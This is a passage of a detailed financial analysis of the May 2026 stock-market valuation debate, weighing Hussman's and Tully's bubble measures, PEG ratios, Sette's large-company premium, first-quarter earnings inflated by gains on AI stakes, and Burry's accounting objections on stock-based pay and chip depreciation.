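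Companies' own investment also supports profits. When a cloud company buys $10 billion of chips, the chipmaker records the revenue at once, while the buyer charges the cost against its profit over several years. Total profit rises in the meantime, but it loses that support if the buying stops. The AI building boom is therefore a reason to doubt that current margins will last, and Hussman later gave this point more prominence. By November, in Hussman Funds' *The Free Money Bubble* (2026), he named AI investment, zero interest rates and pandemic deficits as the three supports of the bubble.

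He expects competition to reduce margins too. High profits attract rivals, who expand production until the excess profit is gone, and he thinks this is already happening in the rush to build AI capacity. Burry's bet against Nvidia similarly assumes that the company's gross margin will fall. The argument applies better to chips and data centers, where rivals can add capacity, than to businesses whose customers find it hard to leave.

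Hussman's most specific evidence against the optimists is that many of the largest technology companies have grown enormously since 2000 but still trade near or above their price/revenue ratios of the late 1990s. A fast-growing company can deserve a high ratio at first, but the ratio should fall as revenue grows. If investors pay 20 times revenue for a company that they expect to grow fivefold and then level off, the ratio should end near 4.

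He suspects that investors are both accepting lower long-term returns and repeatedly moving the same forecast of rapid growth further into the future. He leaves out another possible cause, that the companies now earn more on each dollar of revenue. A doubling of the margin would justify a doubling of the ratio only if the margin lasts, which is the same point in dispute.

### Tully's case and the CAPE

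Shawn Tully reached a similar conclusion in *Fortune* on May 13 without using revenue. He argued that peak profits make P/Es look low. As evidence, he wrote that corporate profits were at a record share of national income and had always fallen back after similar surges. In a recession, by contrast, profits collapse and P/Es jump even if shares are cheap.

His remedy is the CAPE, developed by the Yale economist Robert Shiller, which divides price by the average of the past ten years' inflation-adjusted earnings. If those earnings averaged $2.50 a year for a $100 share with a P/E of 25, its CAPE would be 40.

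The CAPE of the S&P 500 reached 40.3 on May 11, the day after the date in the title of Burry's long warning. In 145 years of data, Tully counted only 21 earlier monthly readings above 40, all between January 1999 and September 2000. By his account, the index took 12 years and five months, until February 2013, to regain its September 2000 level. He overlooks 2007, when the S&P 500 briefly passed that level before the financial crisis pulled it down again. His broader point holds, because someone who bought in late 2000 and kept the shares had gained little after more than a decade.

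His choice of starting date also favors his case. He starts from September 2000, the last month of the run, when the market had already peaked. The first reading above 40 came in January 1999, 14 months before the peak. If the May 2026 crossing corresponds to that one, the CAPE supports Tudor Jones, who thought the rally had a year or more left, more than Burry, who thought it was in its "last months".

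The CAPE also averages out lasting profit growth as if it were a temporary spike. A company with a P/E of 25 has a CAPE of about 27 if its inflation-adjusted profit has grown 2% a year for the past decade. If that profit has grown 10% a year, the CAPE is about 37, even though the latest profit is on trend. As fast-growing companies become a larger share of the market, its CAPE will rise whether or not investors have become careless.

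After ten years of unusually high margins, the CAPE no longer corrects for them, because its average covers only high-margin years. MarketCap/GVA still does, but it treats every improvement in margins as temporary. Tully's and Hussman's measures therefore only partly support each other. In May 2026 both were near or above their 2000 levels, but both would exaggerate the danger if the rise in profits turned out to be permanent.

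### How much a century of data can test

Hussman's chart of valuations and later returns contains many points, but neighboring points share most of their data. For example, the 12-year periods that began in January 1990 and January 1991 have 11 years in common. The years since 1928 contain only eight separate 12-year periods, and Shiller's 145 years contain 14 separate decades. A close fit on so few independent cases is suggestive, and even fewer of them began with valuations like those of 2026. Hussman names two comparable peaks, 1929 and 2000.

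The method did badly in a more recent case. Bukhari (2017), in *Famed Investor Predicts Historic Market Drop*, reported that Hussman expected the S&P 500 to return no more than 1% a year over the next decade. By May 2026 the index had more than tripled. Hussman's assumption that the ratio would move back toward its norm within the period can be wrong even though the arithmetic connecting growth, valuation and return can't be. So far the ratio has risen to new records instead.

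Hussman can reply that the collapse is still to come. He warns in the June letter that investors confuse "the deferral of consequences" with their absence. But he also admits that a market can reach the highest valuation in history only by first passing every lesser extreme, and that valuations have "very little impact on near-term market prospects". An investor who sold at the first record missed all the later ones. High valuations in May 2026 therefore do little to support Burry's claim that the Nasdaq 100 was about to reverse, even if they are good evidence about the 2030s.

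Some economists offer a reason why the ratio might never return to its old norm. Under the "inelastic market hypothesis", people who put money into index funds every month regardless of price push share prices up permanently, because the existing owners are reluctant to sell. Hussman rejects this. He writes that every buyer needs a seller, so money passes through the market without staying in it, and that the return investors expect drives prices.

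He illustrates the point with a dentist in Poughkeepsie who sells one Apple share for 7 cents less than the previous trade. Apple has close to 15 billion shares, so this sale of about $300 lowers the company's market value by about $1 billion. The example is a good argument against the view that prices can't fall much unless a large fraction of investors sell. But a single purchase at 7 cents more would likewise add about $1 billion, and the example doesn't settle whether expectations will change.

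### How Hussman stopped depending on a crash

Years of rising valuations forced Hussman to change how he invests. His main fund owns shares and hedges them with positions that gain when the market falls. It buys put options on stock indexes, which limit its losses. It also sells call options, which give their buyers the right to buy at a set price, so the fund gives up gains above that price.

Besides valuation, Hussman watches what he calls market internals, a gauge of how uniformly different parts of the market are behaving. He takes it as a sign of whether investors are inclined to speculate. In late 2017 he stopped taking a bearish position when internals were favorable, however expensive shares were. This change helped little after the start of 2022, because internals have been unfavorable almost ever since. In September 2024 he began varying the strength of his hedge when internals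 were unfavorable, and from then until May 2026 his results were roughly flat while the market kept climbing.

Hussman went further in February 2026, when he introduced a rule for being "constructive", his word for open to gains, even if shares are very expensive and internals are poor. The rule identifies short sell-offs during which investors remain stubbornly optimistic, because sharp rallies have often followed them. In those weeks the fund removes the calls it has sold and keeps its puts. In May he extended the rule, using some components of his internals gauge, to identify more of these periods.

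Suppose the fund owns $100 of shares, with puts that limit its loss at $95 and sold calls that cap its gain at $100. If the market rises 8%, the fund stays at $100 with the calls in place and reaches $108 without them. If the market falls 30%, the fund is left with $95 in both cases. (The example ignores what the options cost.)

Hussman reports that the extended rule would have classed 19% of the time since 2021 as constructive, and that those weeks account for the entire gain of both the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq 100. This is weak evidence because he devised the rule after seeing those years. He also found similar results in data going back to 1928, which helps, although he had already studied that history for decades.

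The rule's results were more modest in 2026. By early May it had picked out two weeks, one in February and one in March, in which the S&P 500 gained 4.5%. The index was up 7.6% for the year and had risen more than 15% since March 30. Hussman found both weeks with the May extension, after they were over, so his fund had not earned the 4.5% by following the rule. No further constructive week had appeared when he wrote in June.

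Hussman was therefore still bearish during the weeks of Burry's warning, but the timing of a fall mattered much less to him. Burry needs chip shares to drop before his options expire, whereas Hussman uses options to protect shares he owns and expects to be "quite happy even if this bubble never ends". That confidence depends on the new rule working as well in future rallies as it did in past ones.

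## The measures Benzinga cited for a cheap or healthy market

Hussman and Tully judged the market by revenue and profit that companies had already made. In May 2026, Benzinga reported two measures that were more favorable. The S&P 500 looked cheap by one, and the rally looked healthy by the other, Giuseppe Sette's.

The index was not cheap by its ordinary P/E. FactSet's *Earnings Insight* (2026), a regular report from a financial data company, gave a forward P/E of 21.0 on May 8, above the five-year average. Analysts can still consider an index with a high P/E cheap if they account for expected profit growth, and several did so that month.

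### Adjusting a P/E for growth

If two companies' shares each cost $105 and analysts expect both to earn $5 per share in the coming year, both have a forward P/E of 21. The PEG ratio divides the P/E by the expected yearly profit growth in percent. If analysts expect profit after the coming year to grow 22% a year at one company and 10% at the other, their PEGs are 0.95 and 2.1. *Discounted Tech Valuations Signal Compelling Buying Opportunity*, from the large asset manager PGIM, repeats the usual rule of thumb that a PEG of 1.0 is fair value and a lower one may mean a bargain. By that rule, the first company's shares are slightly cheap and the second's are very expensive, although their P/E is the same.

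A fair P/E does not have to equal the growth rate. A company whose profit never grows has an infinite PEG, but its shares are still worth buying if the price is low enough. The ratio also leaves out interest rates and how long the growth will last. If the growth in the example lasts four years, the fast company will then earn about $11 per share and the slow one about $7.30. A buyer today is therefore paying 9.5 times that later profit for the fast company and 14.3 times for the slow one. Measured this way, the slow company is about 50% more expensive, while its PEG is more than twice the fast company's.

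### The readings of May 2026

Ed Yardeni, a veteran strategist who is usually bullish, calculated a PEG of 1.03 for the S&P 500 in early May. According to Yardeni QuickTakes' *Earnings-Led Meltup*, the index had risen 16.1% since its March 30 low, but profit forecasts had risen fast enough to hold down the forward P/E. Analysts' growth forecast for the next three to five years had reached 20.2% a year. Yardeni wrote that the market "looks cheap unless" those expectations collapsed, as they had after 2000. He also suspected the analysts were getting carried away.

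Briefing.com's *The Big Picture* (2026) got almost the same number, 1.05, by a more doubtful method. It divided a P/E of 22.1 by the 21% growth that analysts expected for 2026. But that P/E was based on forecast 2026 profit, which already included the 21% rise, so the calculation counts the same growth twice. Using 2025 profit instead gives a P/E of about 26.7 and a PEG of about 1.3. Dividing 22.1 by the growth expected for 2027, which Yardeni QuickTakes put at 16.9%, also gives about 1.3. Briefing.com concluded only that the market was less overvalued than it seemed and was due for a pullback.

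Even the optimists' growth forecasts varied widely. Goldman Sachs' *The S&P 500 Is Forecast to Climb as Earnings Growth Powers Stocks Higher* (2026) predicted that profit per share would grow 24% in 2026 but only 13% in 2027. Lichtenberg's *Yet another way in which 2026 is looking like 1999* (2026) reported that Deutsche Bank expected 14.2% for 2026. Both banks still forecast that the S&P 500 would end the year at 8,000. Lamont's *A pessimistic take on optimistic growth forecasts* puts the actual growth of S&P 500 companies since 1985 at about 7% a year.

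| Growth figure | Growth per year | PEG at a P/E of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, 2026 | 24% | 0.88 |
| Analysts' long-term forecast, early May | 20.2% | 1.04 |
| Analysts' forecast for 2027 | 16.9% | 1.24 |
| Deutsche Bank, 2026 | 14.2% | 1.48 |
| Goldman Sachs, 2027 | 13% | 1.62 |
| Actual average since 1985 | 7% | 3.0 |

By September the PEG had fallen to its lowest level in at least three decades. Real Investment Advice's *Market Valuation* (2026), from a Houston financial adviser, attributed this entirely to growth forecasts, since the forward P/E was still high. It said the long-term growth forecast was the highest since at least 1995. Yardeni had written in May that the forecast had been higher during the pandemic, so either analysts raised it further over the summer or the two sources used different data.

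### The record of long-term growth forecasts

Since 1985, analysts have on average predicted growth of about 13% a year, nearly twice what companies achieved. If their May 2026 forecasts were also six percentage points too high, growth would be about 14%, the PEG ratio would be close to 1.5, and profit after four years would be 19% below the forecast. If growth fell to its average of 7%, profit would be 37% below the forecast.

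The PEG seems to have looked ordinary at the dot-com peak, although anyone who bought the S&P 500 then lost about half their money in two and a half years. *A Valuation Warning Wall Street Can't Ignore* (2026), from the stock-analysis site WallStSmart, gives a forward P/E of 24.4 for March 2000. Analysts' long-term growth forecast peaked at 18.6% in that bubble, which makes the PEG about 1.3. The site's 25-year average P/E of 16.75, divided by the average growth forecast of 13%, also gives about 1.3. These figures are rough and cover different periods.

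The PEG can rise while prices fall if analysts cut their growth forecasts. Suppose an index has a P/E of 20.8 and expected growth of 20.2%, as in May 2026. Its price then drops 20%, and analysts lower the growth forecast to 12%. If forecast profit for the coming year stays the same, the P/E falls to 16.6 but the PEG rises from 1.03 to about 1.4. An investor who bought the index because it looked cheap would have lost 20%, and the index would now look expensive by its PEG.

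Lamont goes further and treats high growth forecasts as a warning. He relies on Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and colleagues (2024), who found that long-term forecasts help predict later disappointment about profits and later stock returns. In their explanation, good profits make investors too optimistic, which inflates prices, and returns are poor when growth falls short. If that is right, a high growth forecast lowers the PEG but is also a reason to expect poor returns.

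*How Do Investors Form Long-Run Return Expectations*, a paper from the investment firm AQR, shows a similar pattern. In many surveys, the returns investors expected from shares peaked in 2000 and 2021, when valuations implied unusually low returns, and expectations were low in 2009, when shares were cheap. The S&P 500 fell by about a quarter in 2022, but by May 2026 it was roughly 50% above its high at the start of 2022. Investors who held on after 2021 therefore did well, unlike those who bought in 2000.

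Real Investment Advice compared four-year growth forecasts with the growth that followed and found almost no relationship over about 30 years, though that span contains only seven separate four-year periods. The firm also found that analysts lowered their estimates of yearly profit in nine of the ten years from 2016 to 2025. But estimates for 2026 and 2027 were rising, which is the best evidence that this round of optimism had some basis. Companies had been beating the forecasts, and analysts kept raising their estimates even in March, during the war with Iran.

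Lamont admits that recent data are thin because few analysts still publish long-term forecasts. He also admits that he considered Tesla absurdly overvalued in 2016, and that its business then grew enough over the next five years to seemingly justify the price. But one company's growth doesn't show that a whole index can grow enough to justify its price. For every company that succeeded as Tesla did, several with equally high expectations may have failed.

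He also raises the possibility that analysts' forecasts follow prices. South Korean shares had tripled in a year, yet their forward P/E had fallen because profit forecasts rose even faster. Good news about Korean technology companies may have led analysts to raise their forecasts, and prices followed, or prices may have risen first and analysts raised their forecasts to match. In the second case, a low PEG would not answer Burry's warning, because the price rise he distrusted would itself have produced the growth forecasts.

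The growth also came from few companies. Goldman's strategists, whom Lichtenberg cited in May, found that estimates of 2027 profit had risen 8% since January for the S&P 500 as a whole but were roughly unchanged when AI infrastructure and energy companies were excluded. In the second quarter, investment gains at two companies distorted the growth rate of the whole index. Alphabet recorded a gain of $98 billion, mostly from its stake in SpaceX, and Amazon recorded one of $53 billion, largely from its stake in the AI developer Anthropic. According to Real Investment Advice, profits in the index grew 50.4% from a year earlier with these gains and 32.0% without them. A PEG based on the higher figure would be about a third lower, but neither company can count on such a gain again.

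### Technology shares at 25 times forecast profit

The optimists have a better argument that needs no long-term growth forecast. In March 2000 technology shares traded at 58 times forecast profit for the coming year. In May 2026 they traded at 25 times, according to Buchbinder in *Using the Late 90s as a Comp, the AI Boom Still Has Legs*. The 2026 price would equal 58 times profit only if technology companies earned 57% less than analysts expected for the coming year. Analysts often overestimate profits, but an error that large across a whole sector would require a collapse in business.

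Part of the gap still depends on the forecast. Hussman's P/Es for technology shares, 70 in March 2000 and 45 in June 2026, are much closer together than Buchbinder's 58 and 25. Dividing Hussman's figure by Buchbinder's for each date suggests that analysts expected profit to rise within a year by about 20% in 2000 and about 80% in 2026. Both estimates are approximate, especially the second, because the two men may define profit differently and their 2026 figures are a few weeks apart.

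The lower valuation is also confined to technology. The forward P/E of the whole S&P 500 was 21 in May 2026, only about 14% below WallStSmart's figure for March 2000. If technology made up a third of the index on both dates, the other shares traded at about 19 times forecast profit each time. Comparing 25 with 58 is therefore a good reply to the claim that technology shares are as expensive as in 2000, but not to the claim that the rest of the market is.

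LPL Research's *Weekly Market Commentary June 1, 2026* (2026), written by Buchbinder's colleagues, agreed that valuations were high by traditional measures but called a P/E of 21 fair, given the outlook for growth, inflation and interest rates. Investors would need further assumptions about all three to justify a higher P/E. Calling the market fairly valued is easier to defend than calling it cheap based on the PEG, because it doesn't require profits to grow 20% a year into the 2030s.

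### Sette's premium for the largest companies

Sette compares the average P/E of the 100 largest companies in the S&P 500 with the average for the next 100. He considers the bull market intact as long as the largest companies have the higher P/E, whether or not shares are cheap. The reasoning, as Benzinga explained on May 29, is that investors who keep paying more for Nvidia, Microsoft or Amazon are showing confidence that these companies' profits will grow and their businesses will last. Sette thinks investors should watch for the loss of that premium and worry less about the latest scare. Tariffs, the war with Iran, oil prices and inflation had all failed to end the rally.

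Two other comparisons support Sette's claim that investors were still paying extra for size in May 2026, though neither uses his two groups of 100. According to Lichtenberg, the ten largest companies made up 41% of the value of the S&P 500 but earned 34% of its profit. That makes their P/E about 35% higher than that of the other 490 companies, or roughly 25 against 19 when the index as a whole is at 21. TheStreet Pro's *Stop Looking to 1929 and 2000 Comparisons in a 2026 World* put the P/E at 17 for a fund that holds every S&P 500 company in equal amounts, which gives the largest companies little weight.

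It is harder to judge whether the premium can warn of a fall. Reflexivity supplied a chart for the article, but Benzinga's text includes no readings for 2000, 2021 or May 2026, and no level at which an investor should sell. Benzinga says only that wider premiums have "historically coincided with healthier market environments". Such an indicator is useful for describing good markets, but an investor who wants to get out before a fall needs one that changes before the market does.

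In March 2000 the premium was probably large. Technology shares had more than twice the S&P 500's forward P/E. Microsoft, Cisco and Intel were among the largest companies in the index, and Cisco traded at more than 100 times its yearly profit. The next 100 companies also included expensive technology shares, so the exact premium is uncertain. At the end of 2021, Apple, Microsoft and Tesla were among the largest companies and had P/Es well above the market's. Someone who followed Sette's rule would probably have felt reassured at both peaks.

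A warning based on the premium is also likely to come late. Suppose the 100 largest companies have an average P/E of 25, the next 100 have an average of 20, and the largest 100 make up three-quarters of the index's value. If profits and all other share prices stay the same, the largest companies' shares must fall 20% before the premium disappears, and by then the index has lost 15%. If every share falls 40% instead, the averages drop to 15 and 12. The largest companies still have the higher P/E, so the rule never produces a sell signal.

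Changes in profit can make the indicator move in the wrong direction. If the largest companies' profits rise 25% while their prices stay flat, their P/E falls from 25 to 20 and the premium vanishes, although nothing bad has happened. If their profits halve before their prices react, their trailing P/E doubles to 50 and the premium grows, although their business has worsened. A single company can also distort a simple average. If 99 companies have a P/E of 20 and one that barely makes a profit has a P/E of 1,000, the average is nearly 30.

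Other optimists hoped for the change that Sette regards as a danger. TheStreet Pro reported that the equal-weighted fund had beaten the ordinary index by 4.9% so far in 2026, and welcomed this as a sign that investors were moving out of the overvalued giants into the rest of the market. If that continued until the giants had lost their premium, it would mark the end of the bull market under Sette's rule. Jim Paulsen had the opposite worry, that AI shares were rising rapidly and almost alone.

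A late signal can still help if the decline is long. The S&P 500 lost about 49% between March 2000 and October 2002, and an investor who sold after the first 15% would have avoided a further drop of 40%. But in October 1987 the index fell 20% in a single day, too fast for anyone to act on a shrinking premium.

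## First-quarter earnings and InvestorPlace's case against Burry

The PEG ratio and Sette's premium both depend on what investors expect companies to earn, but Jeff Remsburg based his case against Burry on profits that companies had just reported. In his InvestorPlace article of about May 20, he wrote that earnings were "legitimately catching up with" share prices and in many cases outrunning them, and he accused the bears of leaving this out. Separately, he argued that a crash needs a trigger.

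His two colleagues were just as confident. Louis Navellier called the earnings season "stunning" and said share prices fell that week because investors were taking profits as the season wound down. Luke Lango called the drop a "run-of-the-mill pullback" and told readers to stick with AI shares.

### The first-quarter figures

The first four rows of the table show the S&P 500 figures that Remsburg took from FactSet. All four match FactSet's report of May 15, when 91% of the companies had published results. He left out the two revenue figures in the last rows.

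| S&P 500, first quarter of 2026 | Result | Five-year average | How unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings growth from a year earlier | 27.7% | 16.4% | Highest since late 2021 |
| Companies that beat profit forecasts | 84% | 78% | Highest since mid-2021 |
| Earnings surprise (profit above forecast) | 17.9% | 7.3% | Highest since early 2021 |
| Net profit margin | 14.7% | 12.3% | Highest since the series began in 2009 |
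| Revenue growth from a year earlier | 11.4% | 8.7% | Highest since mid-2022 |
| Revenue above forecast | 1.8% | 2.0% | Slightly below average |

Most companies beat forecasts in any quarter, so 84% is good but not extraordinary. The size of the earnings surprise is much more unusual. Revenue beat forecasts by slightly less than it normally does, so companies sold about as much as analysts expected but made far more profit on those sales.

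Profit grew faster than revenue because the net margin widened from 12.8% to 14.7% in a year. If the margin had not changed, profit would have risen 11.4%, as revenue did, so more than half of the profit growth came from the wider margin. Remsburg counts the record margin as a strength, while Hussman and Tully expect margins to fall back. If the margin returned to its five-year average and revenue stayed the same, profit would drop by 16%.

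### Gains on stakes in AI companies

Much of the surprise arrived in a single week. Butters (2026), in *Three “Magnificent 7” Companies Push S&P 500 Earnings Growth to Highest Level*, wrote on May 4 that the index's earnings growth had jumped from 15.0% to 27.1% in seven days. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta supplied 71% of the increase in dollars. Each of the three reported an item that had little to do with its sales that quarter:

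- Alphabet earned $5.11 per share against a forecast of $2.68, including a net gain of $37.7 billion, mostly from a rise in the value of its stakes in private companies.
- Amazon earned $2.78 against a forecast of $1.63, including a pre-tax gain of $16.8 billion on its stake in Anthropic.
- Meta earned $10.44 against a forecast of $6.67, including a tax benefit of $8.03 billion, or $3.13 per share.

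A company can report such a gain without selling anything. Suppose it pays $1 billion for a tenth of a private AI developer, and new investors later buy in at a price that values the whole developer at $50 billion. Its tenth is now worth $5 billion, so the company reports a profit of $4 billion, although it has received no cash.

Alphabet has about 12 billion shares and Amazon about 11 billion. At a tax rate of 21%, Alphabet's gain added roughly $2.45 per share and Amazon's roughly $1.20. Those gains account for the whole earnings surprise at both companies, whose ordinary businesses earned about what analysts had forecast. Meta would still have beaten analysts' forecast without its tax benefit, but by 10% instead of 57%.

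The gains and the tax benefit come to about $51 billion after tax, enough to change the figures for the whole index. FactSet estimated in June that S&P 500 companies would earn $716 billion in the second quarter, which suggests a first-quarter total of around $700 billion. Without the three items, earnings growth falls from 27.7% to about 18%, and the surprise that Remsburg found so striking falls by about half, from 17.9% to 8% or 9%.

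The quarter was still good without them. Growth of 18% is above the five-year average, and the margin would have been about 13.6%, above the previous record of 13.2%. These estimates are rough and don't exclude any similar gains from the year-earlier figures. But the margin estimate is close to the 13.4% that FactSet's *S&P 500 Reporting Highest Revenue Growth Since 2022* lists for late April, before the three companies reported.

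Such gains are poor evidence against a bubble because they grow with investors' enthusiasm for AI. When investors pay more for Anthropic, Amazon's reported profit rises and its P/E falls, so its shares look cheaper. If investors later paid less, Amazon could have to report a loss on the same stake.

### Growth without the largest companies

The "Magnificent 7" are Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla. *“Mag 7” and Other 493 S&P 500 Companies Are Reporting Highest Earnings* (Butters, 2026) reports that their combined earnings rose 63.2% in the first quarter. Earnings at the other 493 companies rose 17.4%, the most since late 2021. Remsburg doesn't cite the 17.4% figure, but it supports his case better than the 27.7% does, because it leaves out Alphabet, Amazon and Meta.

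A few companies still accounted for most of the earnings growth in the fastest-growing sectors. FactSet's May 15 report put earnings growth in information technology at 51.0%, or 28.8% without Nvidia and the memory-chip maker Micron. Micron's earnings per share had risen from $1.56 to $12.20 in a year. Earnings in communication services grew 48.9%, but would have fallen 4.3% without Alphabet and Meta.

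The investor Doug Kass made a similar calculation for all of 2026. In TheStreet Pro's *The Market Bacchanal Rages On*, published on May 13, he wrote that excluding Nvidia and Micron lowers expected S&P 500 earnings growth from about 17% to below 10%. The analysts FactSet surveys expected 21.5% at the time, so his starting figure was low. In July, Butters (2026) excluded the same two companies from second-quarter earnings growth in *Are “Magnificent 7” Companies Still Top Contributors to S&P 500 Earnings Growth* and got a milder result, a fall from 24.7% to 16.8%. Earnings at the other 498 companies were still growing faster than the index's ten-year average of 10.3%.

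Taking out the two biggest contributors lowers the growth of any group. Suppose ten companies earn $10 each, eight of them grow 10%, and two double their profit. Total profit grows 28%, but only 10% without the two leaders, even though nothing is wrong with the other eight. Kass's calculation is more useful as a measure of risk, because Nvidia and Micron both sell to companies building AI data centers and a cut in that spending would hurt both.

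### Whether earnings were catching up with prices

Stock prices outpaced expected earnings during the spring rally, contrary to Remsburg's claim that earnings were catching up with prices. Between March 31 and mid-May, the S&P 500 rose 14.9%, while the profit analysts expected over the next 12 months rose 5.8%, so the forward P/E went from 19.7 to 21.4. About three-fifths of the rise in the index came from investors paying more for each dollar of expected profit.

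The claim is better supported over a longer period. Van Doorn found in *Stocks in this sector of the S&P 500 are getting more attractive* that the index's forward P/E had fallen since the start of 2026, although the index had gained nearly 9%, so earnings forecasts had risen faster than prices. Burry, however, was writing about the last weeks of the rise, when prices had risen much faster than forecasts.

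Investors also reacted coolly to the good results. Shares of companies that beat forecasts rose 1.1% on average around the announcement, about the same as usual, while shares of companies that missed fell 4.6%, compared with a five-year average of 2.9%. That pattern would make sense if share prices already reflected a strong quarter. Carson Group's *Earnings Check-In*, which called the quarter strong, warned that good results were "increasingly priced in".

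### Powell Industries and trailing P/Es

Remsburg also objected to the way pessimists measure valuation, because a trailing P/E can make a fast-growing company look more expensive than it is.

Suppose a share costs $200, and the company earned $0.50, $0.75, $1.25, $1.50 and $2.50 per share in five successive quarters. A website that has not yet added the latest quarter counts $4.00 of yearly profit and shows a P/E of 50, while one that has added it and dropped the oldest counts $6.00 and shows a P/E of 33. If the company keeps earning $2.50 a quarter, today's price is only 20 times the coming year's profit.

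His example was Powell Industries, an electrical equipment maker whose shares he owns. The shares had risen more than 300% in a year, and financial websites gave trailing P/Es from the low 30s to the mid-50s. Remsburg attributed the spread to the choice of earnings period and considered 33 more accurate. If that alone explains it, Powell's yearly profit must have been about two-thirds higher in one period than the other. He gives no profit figures to check this against, and websites can also disagree because one uses an outdated price or share count.

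Remsburg does give figures for orders. Powell took $490 million of new orders in its latest quarter, 97% more than a year earlier, and then won a $400 million order for an AI data center. Remsburg expected the P/E to fall further once that order became revenue, but it will fall only if profit then rises faster than the share price. The price had already risen more than 300%, which is more than quadrupling, while quarterly orders nearly doubled. Even with the $400 million added to the quarter, orders were only about 3.6 times the year-earlier figure.

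Powell is a fair example of how a trailing P/E can mislead, but one company can't show how often that happens. Remsburg picked a share that he owned and that had already quadrupled, so there was likely to be a good explanation for its rise. A proper test would count how many of all the shares that had risen as much had the profits to match.

Allowing for the lag makes less difference for the whole index than it might for Powell. In mid-May the S&P 500's trailing P/E was 28.3, about 21% above its ten-year average. Its forward P/E, which doesn't have the lag, was 13% above its own average. Shares were still more expensive than usual, even if analysts' forecasts of rapid growth were right.

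### Burry's adjustment for stock-based pay

Remsburg accepted companies' reported profits, but Burry had argued a month before his warning that these were inflated. On April 7, he presented a new method of adjusting the profits of Nasdaq 100 companies for stock-based pay, the shares that companies give employees as part of their wages, in *AP SBC* (Burry, 2026). He had studied more than 1,000 annual reports covering ten years, according to Moneywise's *‘Big Short’ investor Michael Burry says Wall Street has been overstating tech*.

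US companies report profit under generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP). Under these rules, a company generally deducts the value of shares it grants to employees from its profit, using their value on the day of the grant. By the time employees receive the shares, the price may have doubled or tripled. If the company then buys back the same number of shares to keep its other owners' stakes from shrinking, it has to pay the higher price.

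In *The Profit That Wasn't*, Krasnova describes how Burry calculates owners' profit. He starts with GAAP profit, adds back the recorded expense for stock-based pay, and subtracts the market value of the shares employees received and the taxes the company paid on them. Suppose a company reports a profit of $100 after recording $10 of stock-based pay. Its employees receive shares now worth $22, and it pays $5 in related taxes. Burry would put the owners' profit at $83 ($100 + $10 − $22 − $5).

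He estimated that shareholders across the Nasdaq 100 receive 83.49 cents of each dollar of GAAP profit. A P/E of 30 on reported profit is therefore about 36 by his estimate (30 ÷ 0.8349).

Burry also wrote that the index's true P/E was nearer 43 than the 30 quoted on Wall Street. JBizNews' *Michael Burry Warns of Stock Crash as AI-Driven Tech Rally* reported the 83 cents and the 43 as though one led to the other, but a P/E of 43 requires a different starting point. Wall Street analysts often leave stock-based pay out of their profit figures, so their totals are higher than those under GAAP. The table uses Burry's ten-year totals for 97 companies.

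| Measure of profit | Ten-year total | P/E, if it is 30 on GAAP profit | P/E, if it is 30 on Wall Street's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street's figure | $5.8 trillion | 25 | 30 |
| GAAP profit | $4.9 trillion | 30 | 36 |
| Burry's owners' earnings | $4.1 trillion | 36 | 42 |

The figure of 43 therefore holds only if the original 30 came from Wall Street's adjusted profits. Burry's own estimate gives 36 when applied to GAAP profit.

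Burry's average depends heavily on Tesla. Kundu, in *Michael Burry of "The Big Short" fame warns of inflated tech stock*, reports that excluding the company lowers the overstatement of GAAP profit from about 20% to 12.5%, because of Elon Musk's enormous pay package. At 12.5%, a P/E of 30 would become 34. Burry estimates the overstatement at 28.9% for Nvidia, 21% for Amazon, 9.8% for Microsoft and only 1.3% for Micron. His adjustment therefore hardly affects Micron, one of the companies that contributed most to the first quarter's growth.

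The adjustment also reflects the boom that Burry is criticizing. He values employees' shares at the market price, which after a decade of rising prices is far above their value when granted. Shareholders bear that cost if the company buys the shares back, but the gap would shrink for newly granted shares if prices stopped rising.

Even if Burry is right about the level of profit, his adjustment doesn't necessarily change the growth rate. Suppose reported profit rises 27.7%, from $100 to $127.70, and shareholders receive 83.49% of it in both years. Their profit rises from $83.49 to $106.62, which is also 27.7%. Growth would be lower only if the overstatement were getting worse. Burry thinks the overstatement is getting worse at Meta, where he estimates that shareholders received about 83% of reported profit over the decade but 64% in fiscal 2025.

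A comparison of P/E ratios with the dot-com years needs to adjust both periods for stock-based pay. In 2000, US companies did not have to deduct the cost of most employee stock options from profit. Raising only the 2026 P/E would make current valuations look worse by comparison than they are.

### Three years or six for a chip

Burry's other accounting objection concerns depreciation, which spreads the cost of equipment over the years a company expects to use it. For example, a cloud company might buy a chip for $30,000 and earn $12,000 a year from it after other costs. If it writes the chip off over three years, it charges $10,000 a year and reports an annual profit of $2,000. If it uses six years instead, it charges $5,000 a year and reports $7,000.

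The chip and the cash are the same under both schedules. If the chip lasts six years, the longer schedule is correct. If the company has to scrap it after three, it must write off the remaining $15,000 at once. Its total profit over the three years is $6,000 under either schedule, but with the longer one it reports $21,000 before taking the write-off.

According to Fortune (2025), Burry claims that many companies quietly lengthened their depreciation schedules from about three years to as many as six. Meta's filings support him on the direction of the change. The company depreciated servers and network equipment over four to five years until 2024 and adopted a new schedule in January 2025. An increase to six years would be much less than the doubling he describes.

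According to Valens Research, Burry estimated the effect at $176 billion of missing depreciation over three years. He thought it could inflate Oracle's earnings by up to 27% and Meta's by 21% in 2028. The effect is much smaller relative to the earnings of the whole S&P 500. It averages about $59 billion a year, or roughly 2% of the $2.8 trillion that the index's companies would earn in a year at their first-quarter rate. That share could grow as companies buy more chips.

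The objection applies to companies that buy AI chips, such as Meta and Oracle. Nvidia and Micron record revenue when they sell, regardless of the buyer's depreciation schedule. If chips wore out in three years, Nvidia might sell more replacements, as long as its customers could afford them.

InvestorPlace had covered this accusation in November 2025, in an article Lango co-wrote, headlined with the question of whether the tech rally was "built on a lie". Remsburg's reply to Burry in May doesn't mention it.

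### The replies from Nvidia and its customers

Nvidia replied directly to Burry's accounting claims in a memo to Wall Street analysts. The memo can't be a reply to his May 2026 warning, because Bloomberg's *Burry Defends His Nvidia Criticism as Company Pushes Back* (2025) had reported it six months earlier. The Miami Herald nevertheless presented it as a reaction to one of his May 2026 posts.

In its memo, Nvidia disputed what Burry had written about stock-based pay, but its most concrete argument was about how long chips last. Dubach reports in *Michael Burry's $379 Newsletter* that Nvidia pointed to its A100 chips, released in 2020, which customers were still using heavily. The company said these chips had kept "meaningful economic value" and that this justified depreciating chips over four to six years. Burry stood by his analysis.

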